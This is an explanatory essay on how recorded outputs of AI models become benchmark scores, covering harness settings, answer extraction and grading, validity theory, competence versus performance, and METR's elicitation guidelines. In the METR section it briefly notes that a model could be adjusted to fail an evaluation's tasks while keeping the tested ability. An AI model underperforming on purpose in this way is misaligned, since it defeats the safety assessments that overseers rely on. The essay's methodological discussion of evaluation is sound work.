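# Which recorded outputs count as the measured capability in AI evaluations

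## From a model's recorded output to a benchmark score

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. For language models, the test is usually a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, a stored correct answer or set of checks for each one, and a procedure that turns the model's responses into a score, most often the percentage correct.

The construct is the ability that the makers of a test want to measure, such as graduate-level chemistry knowledge. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from a record of what the model wrote or did. That record partly reflects the ability, but it can also reflect the prompt, a length limit, a crashed server or the program that did the marking.

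An evaluator who has named a construct must also choose a measurement target, the exact quantity to estimate. It might be accuracy under one fixed procedure or the best accuracy reachable with reasonable effort. Estimating the best reachable accuracy takes a good deal of elicitation, which means work on prompts, tools or training to bring out what a model is able to do.

### One question through the harness

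An invented example is the question "A cyclist rides at 18 kilometres per hour for 40 minutes; how far does she travel?" The answer is 12 km. The construct, or what the question is meant to measure, is the ability to solve short word problems about speed and distance.

A harness is the software that sends questions to a model, stores its outputs and scores them. Two open-source examples are lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to lm-evaluation-harness's *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness puts a row of the dataset into a prompt template, sends the request and stores the response. It then extracts the answer from the response, compares it with the dataset's reference answer and averages the scores over questions.

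The prompt template is the fixed text around the question. For the cyclist question, it might include an instruction to finish with a line that starts with "Answer:". There is no standard template. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares four code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. One template ends by asking the model to think step by step and doesn't specify an answer format. Two require a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter, and the fourth only asks for the chosen option. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in another.

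Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of one. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a raw number $z_i$, and the sampling software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model gives the token "12" a probability of 75% and the token "120" a probability of 25%. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 squares the ratio between them, from 3:1 to 9:1, so "12" comes up 90% of the time. At $T = 2$, it comes up about 63% of the time. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). Even then, the text often differs between runs. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,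 a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of this variation and gives one cause as the way a provider batches many users' requests together.

The model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches the limit on new tokens. This limit can affect the score more than anything else. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, and changed only this setting. With a limit of 8 tokens, accuracy was 0.08% and every response hit the limit. With 256 tokens, accuracy was 51.55% and 59.2% of responses had no proper ending. With 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18% and the limit cut off 0.2% of responses. The 256-token score is more misleading than the 8-token score because it looks ordinary, while 0.08% is obviously not a measure of the model's arithmetic.

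At this point, the harness stores the start of the log. The log is the full record of a run, including instructions, reasoning, tool calls, errors, final answer and grading. In the cyclist example, it fits on a page. It is much longer for an agent, a model that works in a loop, using tools and acting over many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. It argues that the log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is another source of variation.

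### Generated text or option probabilities

A harness can also score a model without having it write anything. Give the cyclist question four options (12 km, 27 km, 120 km, 720 km), append each option to the prompt in turn, and read off how probable the model finds it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, writes the log-likelihood of an option as

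$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an option made of $\ell$ tokens. The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Every extra token adds another negative term, so long options start at a disadvantage, and a common correction divides the sum by $\ell$. The correction can change the answer. An option of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a log-likelihood of about −1.61, and an option of four tokens at 0.6 each has about −2.04, so the short one wins. Per token the values are −0.80 and −0.51, and the long one wins. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists both versions as defaults for multiple-choice tasks.

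Comparing the probabilities assigned to the answer options removes the need to sample text and search it for an answer. It also changes the task, because choosing one of four listed distances is easier than producing a distance without options. Evaluators can't always use this method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used option probabilities for open-weight models but generated text for closed models, whose probabilities were not accessible.

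The two methods can agree closely. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Verma got 77.2% and 75.2% from Qwen3-14B by reading generated answers, and 75.8% from option probabilities after a plain prompt. Another run, which kept the chat format and used the probability of each answer letter at the first position of the reply, gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The chat format did not reliably put the letter at that position, so the low score reflects a mismatch between template and scoring method and is almost no evidence about the model's knowledge. The gap between this first-position scoring and generated answers was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so no standard correction would work.

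### Extractor, fallback and grader

When the model does write, the part of the scoring program called the extractor has to find the answer in the text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which two models answer a question about a runner's speed. One model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A model trained further from it ended with the letter B inside a LaTeX box. An extractor that looks only for boxes counts the second answer and misses the first, and over a whole benchmark such misses can shift a result by tens of points. Many extractors therefore try several patterns in turn. The one in *SLMJury* (2026) looks for GSM8K's special answer marker, then a box, then a phrase such as "final answer is", and takes the last number in the text if it finds none of these.

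The fallback is what a scoring program does when the extractor finds no answer, and here practice splits:

- Count it as wrong. Inspect's pattern-matching scorers do this, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) does it even for outputs that contain an API failure message, which is hardly the model's doing.
- Pick an option at random. *ABCD* (2026) describes this rule in the code of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With ten options, about one unreadable output in ten scores as correct by luck.
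- Drop it from the average. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unreadable outputs and refusals alike. There it hardly mattered, since 101,977 of 102,048 outputs received a score.

Counting unreadable outputs as wrong can push a score below chance. Epoch AI reports a mean of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, and attributes the low score to answers in the wrong format. Readers can interpret that figure if they know how unreadable outputs were scored, but often they don't know. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of the released scoring code of benchmarks for models that handle images, found that the treatment of unreadable outputs varies between peer-reviewed benchmarks and goes unreported.

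The extracted answer then goes to the grader, which decides whether it is right. The grader can be a matching rule, a set of software tests, a person or another language model, called a judge model. Matching rules can fail on trivial differences in formatting. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* mentions a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. Evaluators must also decide how to grade a response that offers both 12 km and 120 km. The rule-based scorer in *ASTERISM* (2026) rejects hedged answers that name several options.

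The last step is to average the scores. If the model answered each question several times, the harness first reduces those attempts to one value per question. By default, lm-evaluation-harness uses the first attempt and ignores the others. The harness then averages over questions, so the result depends on which records are included in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four questions: one right answer, one wrong answer, one error in the scoring code and one judge model verdict that the harness could not parse. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the right and wrong answers. If the error had occurred while the model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to score such runs on whatever existed at that point, the accuracy could have been one third.

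### Six records of the cyclist question

Suppose six attempts at the cyclist question produced the outputs below, and three simple rules score them. The first rule takes the number after "Answer:". The second takes the last number in the text, like the sample scorer in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. The third checks whether the characters "12" occur anywhere.

| Recorded output | Number after "Answer:" | Last number | "12" anywhere |
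|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: 12 km | right | right | right |
| Answer: twelve kilometres | none found | none found | wrong |
| She covers 12 km in those 40 minutes. | none found | wrong (40) | right |
| 18 × 40 = 720, and 720 / 60 = (token limit) | none found | wrong (60) | wrong |
| I can't help with this request. | none found | none found | wrong |
| 18 × 40 = 720, and 720 / 6 = 120. Answer: 120 km | wrong (120) | wrong (120) | right |

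If unreadable outputs count as wrong, the rules give one, one and three right answers out of six. If they are excluded from the average, the "Answer:" rule gives one out of two, so its score rises from 17% to 50% for the same outputs. The three answers that the search for "12" counts as right include 120 km, which is wrong. A judge model told to accept equivalent wording would probably also count three as right, but with "twelve kilometres" in place of 120 km.

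Each of these outputs leaves some doubt about whether the model has the ability. "Twelve kilometres" is the right distance, but written in words. The sentence about 40 minutes also has the right distance, but the model ignored an explicit instruction about where to put it. The calculation cut off by the token limit has every step except the last division, and we can't know whether the model would have reached 12. The refusal contains no arithmetic. The answer of 120 km is wrong by a factor of ten, though the model evidently multiplied speed by time. Even "Answer: 12 km" is open to doubt, since the model may have seen the question in training or guessed.

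### What a record can contain

The final answer is only one feature among several that an evaluator could count:

- the final answer, here a distance
- its wording, such as digits or words, "km" or "kilometres"
- its format, meaning whether it stands where the prompt asked for it
- the reasoning before it, which may be sound under a wrong answer or muddled under a right one
- the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, where the evaluator can get them
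- tool actions, for instance an agent that runs the multiplication in Python instead of doing it itself
- a refusal, which Inspect does not treat as an error by default but scores on whatever the agent produced, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains
- truncation, by the evaluator's own token limit or by a provider whose real limit is lower than the advertised one
- a software error in the harness, the test environment or the connection to the model

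An evaluator choosing which features of an output to score can make two mistakes. The first is counting a feature that is irrelevant to the ability being measured. If the correct answer is 12 km, for example, a rule might reject "twelve kilometres" because it is spelled out, or accept 120 km because it starts with 12. The second is ignoring a relevant feature, as when a scorer reads only the last line and misses a correct distance stated just above it. Both mistakes add to what validity theory calls construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in scores caused by something other than the ability being measured. Statisticians can also divide the variation in scores into variance components, each from one source, such as questions, prompts, graders or repeated runs. NIST, the US standards agency, has applied this kind of analysis to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

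It can be hard to decide whether a feature of a model's output is part of the capability being measured. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the answer extractor failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones. The paper counts these failures as wrong answers, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in Korean. That is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure following Korean instructions. If it is meant to measure only subject knowledge, the model's Korean score reflects almost entirely something else, because the extractor found an answer in only about 2% of the responses. An improved extractor later brought the failure rate below 15% for every model.

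## What validity theory says about relevant and irrelevant features

Whether Gemma's unreadable Korean answers should lower its score depends on what the test is for, and reading the outputs more closely won't settle it. Psychologists face the same problem with tests of people, and they developed validity theory to work out what must be true for a score to support a claim about the test-taker. Philosophers of science have made a similar distinction for laboratory measurements, and this section starts with theirs because it is simpler.

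### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward's *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) distinguishes data, the records an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable facts about the world that those records are evidence for. One of its examples is the melting point of lead, about 327 °C. No single thermometer reading establishes it. Repeated readings vary because each depends not only on the melting point but also on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer notices that the lead has begun to melt. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but not why one particular reading was 327.4 °C.

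Phenomena occur in many settings and different procedures can detect them, while data depend on the peculiarities of one apparatus. Researchers begin to suspect an artifact if an effect appears only in one specialised body of data or varies greatly with the details of the procedure.

A model's stored output and its benchmark score are both data in this sense. The score looks like a finished measurement, but Bogen and Woodward's examples of data include error rates in psychological experiments. The capability, if there is one, is the phenomenon. Verma's runs of Qwen3-14B on MMLU fit this distinction. Two rather different procedures, reading generated answers and comparing option probabilities after a plain prompt, gave nearly the same score. The score fell below chance only when Verma combined the chat format with first-letter scoring, as would be expected of an artifact.

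The mean of the thermometer readings is a good estimate of the melting point only if the experimenter has removed systematic errors, and if the many small causes of error that remain are independent, have roughly equal effects and raise readings as often as they lower them. Random variation in a model's choice of words may come close to meeting these conditions. An extractor that misses correct answers does not meet them, because it can only lower the score if missed answers count as wrong. Adding more questions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

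Physicists also discard most of their records. In the experiment at CERN that detected weak neutral currents (a kind of particle interaction) in 1973, the researchers took about 290,000 photographs and thought roughly 100 of them were evidence. Other interactions could leave similar tracks, so the researchers had to control for those before they could use the hundred photographs as evidence. An evaluator may likewise drop runs in which a server crashed, but needs a reason that doesn't depend on how dropping them affects the score.

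Sometimes the measuring device itself needs testing, as when an evaluator doubts a grader. Physicists faced a similar problem in the 1920s, when laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether elements like carbon emit protons when alpha particles hit them. Both laboratories relied on people counting faint flashes through a microscope. The Cambridge group investigated the observers and found that even trained ones could not reliably tell proton flashes from alpha-particle flashes.

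Data may not reflect any real phenomenon. In the early twentieth century, for example, French physicists reported detecting N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. *Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) defends the distinction between the two against several criticisms, but an evaluator who accepts it still has to find out whether a word like "reasoning" refers to one phenomenon, several or none.

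### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists face that problem when they have no agreed measure of a trait. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argue that an investigator who wants to validate a test as a measure of a construct has to find out which constructs account for the variance in the test's scores.

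Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. If somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, they have to consider rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. A theory of anxiety would predict the first two results, and the near-zero correlations count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs. A construct with no such ties to observation is not scientifically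 admissible.

They also show how to put rough bounds on the irrelevant part of a score. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. Say a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that does call for creativity, then about 36% is relevant, so that

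$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \;\le\; \text{share due to creativity} \;\le\; 1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$$

The lower bound is tentative because the laboratory problem and the test may share some irrelevant variance. The range is very wide, but it is at least an estimate rather than a verdict of "valid".

Correlations between benchmarks are harder to interpret for language models, because larger models do better at most things. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly without sharing any particular skill. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. The standard psychological method for finding a common ability behind many test scores produced a dominant factor that appeared to reflect model size.

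Watching how people take a test gives another kind of evidence about what it measures. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics. People can also disagree about what the construct means. One psychologist may take aggressiveness to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't, so Cronbach and Meehl require the investigator to state the theory clearly enough for others to reject it.

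### Irrelevant variance and missing parts

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two threats to construct validity. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a test is too broad, so that something besides the construct affects the scores. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. He thinks every assessment has both.

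Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy for some test takers. For example, dense prose can make a history exam too hard for poor readers who know the history, and a reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage. For language models, an extractor that recognises only boxed answers adds irrelevant difficulty for models that don't use boxes, and a question that appeared in the training data adds irrelevant easiness. Messick mostly describes reliable variance, which recurs when the test is repeated, so rerunning the benchmark won't remove it.

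He writes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had set standards for a broader construct, "mathematical power", which included it. The same sentence in a student's answer can therefore be irrelevant in one assessment and part of the construct in another. The decision depends on how strong the evidence and arguments are that a source of variance belongs to the construct.

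AI researchers have mostly worried about underrepresentation when benchmarks are claimed to measure broad abilities. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no finite dataset could measure "general" language understanding or object recognition. They found that the tasks in such benchmarks seemed to have been chosen for convenience, whereas a test of general ability should draw its tasks from a theory of that ability. A test can also become too narrow if its makers remove too much when cleaning it up.

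Some changes that remove irrelevant difficulty from a question also remove part of what it is meant to measure. For example, one word problem asks how far a cyclist travels in 40 minutes at 18 km/h. An evaluator could accept "twelve kilometres" as well as "12 km" without changing the capability being measured. Offering four distances to choose from would avoid the need to extract an answer from text, but it would also let a model rule out 720 km as absurd for a 40-minute ride. Replacing the story with "18 × 40 / 60 =" would prevent any misunderstanding of the wording, but the model would no longer have to turn a description into a calculation.

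Some invented numbers make the damage visible. Model A turns 60% of word problems into the right calculation and never slips in the arithmetic. Model B gets the right calculation 95% of the time and carries out 90% of calculations correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, and a wrong calculation always gives a wrong answer, the scores are:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 60% | 85.5% |
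| Bare calculations | 100% | 90% |

If the construct is arithmetic, the bare calculations rank the two models correctly, and the stories add irrelevant difficulty. If the construct is solving word problems, the bare calculations wrongly rank the weaker model first, because they leave out the step where the two differ most.

A more generous scoring rule can do similar harm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. Each photograph has one official label, although by one estimate about 20% have several plausible ones. To compensate, the scoring rule allows five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" get full marks. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" get none, even if the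 picture shows a dog sitting in a street and every guess is reasonable. The rule reduces the irrelevant difficulty of choosing among plausible labels, but it also stops penalising absurd guesses, and avoiding those is surely part of recognising images.

### A causal link or an argument

Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, validity is a fact about the world, like whether a thermometer responds to heat. An evaluator can apply this view to the scoring rule of a chemistry test by asking whether a model would score higher if it knew more chemistry. If the extractor finds an answer in only 2% of responses, the score would hardly rise.

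The definition requires that graduate-level chemistry knowledge exist in a model as something that can vary, and writing a chemistry benchmark doesn't show that it does. But taken literally, the definition doesn't limit what else can affect the scores. A chemistry test written in difficult English would count as valid because chemistry knowledge affects the scores, even if reading skill affects them twice as much.

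The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used. In his account, the evaluator sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from observed performance to a conclusion, and the conclusion is valid to the extent that this argument is complete, coherent and plausible. The same score can therefore support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

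Freiesleben and Zezulka put this account into a short formula for benchmarks:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measurements from a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions and $I$ is the claim that somebody wants to make. The measurements and the assumptions together must imply the claim. They give a procedure in four steps:

1. Define the claim, including its construct and how far it reaches.
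2. Specify the conditions under which the scores would support it.
3. Provide evidence for and against each condition.
4. Restrict the claim to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

In Verma's token-limit experiment, $M$ is Qwen3-8B's score of 51.55% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens. If $I$ is "this model can solve about half of such problems", then $A$ must include the assumption that the limit did not stop the model before it reached its answers. The log is strong evidence against that assumption, since most of the responses had no proper ending. The score still supports the narrower claim that the model solves about half of such problems within 256 tokens. A failed assumption leaves the broad claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. In this case, the far higher score with a longer limit did show that.

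Broader claims need more conditions. Inferring the expected score on further questions of the same kind, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call generalisation, requires test questions that are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Extrapolation to other benchmarks requires performance that holds up across related tasks and data. Conceptualisation, which draws conclusions about the task in the abstract, requires among other things that the scoring rule reflect success at the task. An evaluation with a bad extractor can meet the statistical conditions, because its scores can accurately predict what the same extractor would report on new questions. The fault matters only when someone interprets those scores.

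ImageNet illustrates the fourth step. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence of how models rank but are much more cautious about absolute error rates.

They regard the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary. The causal account concerns what validity is (ontology), and the argument-based account concerns how researchers can justify their inferences (epistemology). This seems right for choosing a scoring rule, because each account covers a weakness in the other. An evaluator who knows only that validity is a causal link still doesn't know what to check. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation", and an argument can be coherent and plausible yet have no connection to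 what produced the scores.

### Competence and performance

Conditions that stop an ability from showing can also affect a score. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion). Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but the cause may be poor motor control. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects rested on a surface or floated, the infants stared longer at the floating ones.

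Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without the contentious word "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student can have the competence and still fail. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers more readily suspect that a language model succeeded without competence than consider that a competent model might have failed for some other reason. They call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight".

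In their account, three kinds of auxiliary factor can hide a competence. The task may make an extra demand, as when a test of whether a model tracks grammar asks it to explicitly judge two sentences. The model may have too little computation, for instance because it has to answer without intermediate steps. Or another process inside the network may interfere. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) found that a network could have a general method and still do badly on new sums until later training removed the answers it had memorised.

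*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, one not trained to follow instructions, that cannot answer in the format of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. The paper points out that such a model may still show this competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions. A harness that keeps only the final text would lose that evidence.

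### When a failure has a good excuse

The distinction is easy to abuse. Someone convinced that a model has an ability can blame every failure on the prompt, the format or too little thinking time, and then no result could show that the model lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf partly address this problem by setting two conditions on an extra demand. It must degrade performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the construct. An evaluator can test the first condition by removing the demand. If the model still fails, the demand doesn't explain the failure.

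Some failures reflect a missing ability even when an irrelevant obstacle could explain them. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone takes this as a case in which the distinction between performance and competence confirmed a difference between minds, because the ability was still missing after the researchers removed the obstacle.

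Success after the change doesn't by itself show that the test taker has the ability, because the new test may be easier. The evaluator also needs to give the new test to a test taker that definitely lacks the ability, which should still fail. Cronbach and Meehl describe an earlier use of this method, in which the makers of a scale for attitudes to the church compared churchgoers with people who didn't attend. If the two groups' scores hadn't differed, there would have been serious doubt that the scale measured those attitudes.

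For word problems, an evaluator can easily make such a test taker by deleting the speeds from the questions, so that no model can work out the distances. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model scores 20% when it has to write an answer and 70% when it can choose from four options. With the speeds deleted, it scores 0% and 45%. The options evidently help the model pick the right answer without solving the problem, so most of the rise from 20% to 70% is no evidence of a hidden ability. If the model had scored 25% with options and no speeds, which is the level of guessing, the excuse would be much more plausible.

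A dispute about analogies shows what researchers can and can't settle with these checks. Language models did well on puzzles with letter strings (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) but worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool like a Python interpreter. If they are right, a model given the interpreter should recover, whereas a model that can count but can't reason by analogy should still do badly. But no experiment can determine whether keeping track of positions is part of analogical reasoning, because that depends on how researchers define the construct.

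One failed rescue also doesn't prove that an ability is missing, because some other obstacle may remain. Someone who claims the ability exists can always propose another obstacle, but each proposal should be harder to justify than the last. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a claim about a construct cannot survive recurrent negative results. By Bogen and Woodward's test for artifacts, an ability that appears under only one carefully chosen prompt is a poor candidate for a phenomenon.

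People and models should be judged by the same standard. Linguists commonly excuse human slips as performance errors, while critics of language models may demand near-perfect accuracy before they grant competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) offers two consistent options. If contingent obstacles prevent models from showing what they can do, it may be reasonable to discount some of their errors too. If human competence is less perfect than linguists assume, human errors under matched conditions should count.

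The weakest part of the reply to the objection is the phrase "ideal conditions". Millière and Rathkopf treat a small budget of thinking tokens as an obstacle, and it would be odd to deny that Qwen3-8B can do school mathematics because someone cut it off after 256 tokens. But a program that tried every possible proof would eventually prove anything provable, and few people would call it a competent mathematician. Somewhere between these cases, extra computation stops revealing an ability and starts substituting for it. The definition of competence doesn't specify that point, so the evaluator has to choose a budget and justify it.

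## How the purpose of an evaluation decides what counts

How much computation to allow a model depends on what somebody will do with the score. A researcher comparing two ways of training a model can give both versions 1,000 tokens per question and see which does better. A government that fears a model could help criminals break into a power company's network has to allow roughly as much as the criminals would pay for. A firm choosing a model for its helpline should allow what it can afford per customer. Evaluators also need a measurement target to decide whether bad formatting, refusals and crashes count. The researcher's target is performance under one fixed procedure, the government's is the capability reachable with reasonable elicitation, and the firm's is the performance its users would experience.

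### Rankings under a fixed procedure

Under a fixed procedure, every model gets the same questions, prompt, token limit and grader, and the evaluator makes no repairs for any of them. The scores may all be too low, but if a strict answer format lowers each model's score by five points, the differences between models are still right.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks have contributed to science mainly through their rankings rather than the scores themselves. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they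 could make it. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracies don't carry over like this, even between datasets as similar as the original and rebuilt ImageNet test sets.

A comparison between two approaches can be enough for a large decision, even if nobody knows exactly how well either one performs. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which state-of-the-art AI could not beat simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding.

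Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that adding weak models can change which of two stronger models ranks higher. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average rank becomes 2. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

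Rankings can also disagree because models are unequally prepared for a test. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and a worse model may have seen more material resembling the test. Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same task-specific data before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Rankings agreed across benchmarks after the extra training, but disagreed strongly without it, even when the benchmarks aimed at similar tasks or the models came from the same family. This is good evidence that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. However, the new scores rank what models can do after further training, which is more useful to a buyer who plans to fine-tune than to one who will use the model as sold.

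Treating every model the same way can still put some at a disadvantage. Lyu's box-only extractor penalises some models for how they format answers, and Verma's first-letter scoring lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score far more than Mistral-7B's. An evaluator who only wants to rank models still has to check that difficulty unrelated to the measured capability is about the same for every model.

### Capability reachable with reasonable elicitation

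A ranking is little help to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, because all the models on the list may be harmless, or none of them may be. A low score is reassuring only if other people couldn't easily raise it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for this target in 2024. They give several reasons not to test the model just as it is. Somebody might steal or download it and train it further. If many people have access, some will try clever prompts and tools. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the ability being tested. That is harder to do if the evaluator actively tries to improve the model's performance.

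"Reasonable" elicitation needs some limit, and in its companion protocol METR sets one by asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The protocol also recommends giving the model computation worth at least twice the cost of the human labour that the task needs, with no maximum.

No evaluator can do all the elicitation that a determined attacker might. METR's shortcut is to do some of it, look at the runs that still fail, and treat each failure according to how easily someone could fix it. This requires sorting failures into types:

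- "Spurious" failures have little to do with capability. A bug fix, a small amount of training or some work on the agent's software removes them, and the same fix works for almost every kind of task. METR's examples include software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, for instance, or struggles to use information from earlier in a long task.
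- "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for the task at hand that could cause trouble on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help here and produce careless mistakes elsewhere.

Bugs always count as spurious failures, including bugs in the task or the grader. Habits of the model are harder to classify, and METR gives some tests for them. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, should be able to learn to identify examples of it with high accuracy. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. By this last test, repeatedly giving up early with tokens to spare is a spurious failure, while misjudging how many tokens an approach will take, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real one.

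A similar test applies when a model fails because it lacks knowledge. The failure is spurious if an evaluator could supply the knowledge by adding one piece of text, such as today's date, to the prompt for every task, and real if the missing fact matters to only one task.

When a spurious failure occurs in the final test, METR allows the evaluator to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the error and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Rerunning the task gives the best evidence because the model still has to do the work. Patching saves money if a run of several hours failed near the end. Counting the run as a success is cheapest, but it credits the model with something it hasn't done. For example, a model that refused to write an attack program might not have been able to write one. The risk of overestimating the model is easier to accept in a safety assessment,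 where underestimating it is usually worse.

Evaluators can repair spurious failures in the final test, but not real ones. They should try to overcome real failures beforehand on separate development tasks, and must then accept the ones that remain. They can treat tradeoffs as either kind of failure.

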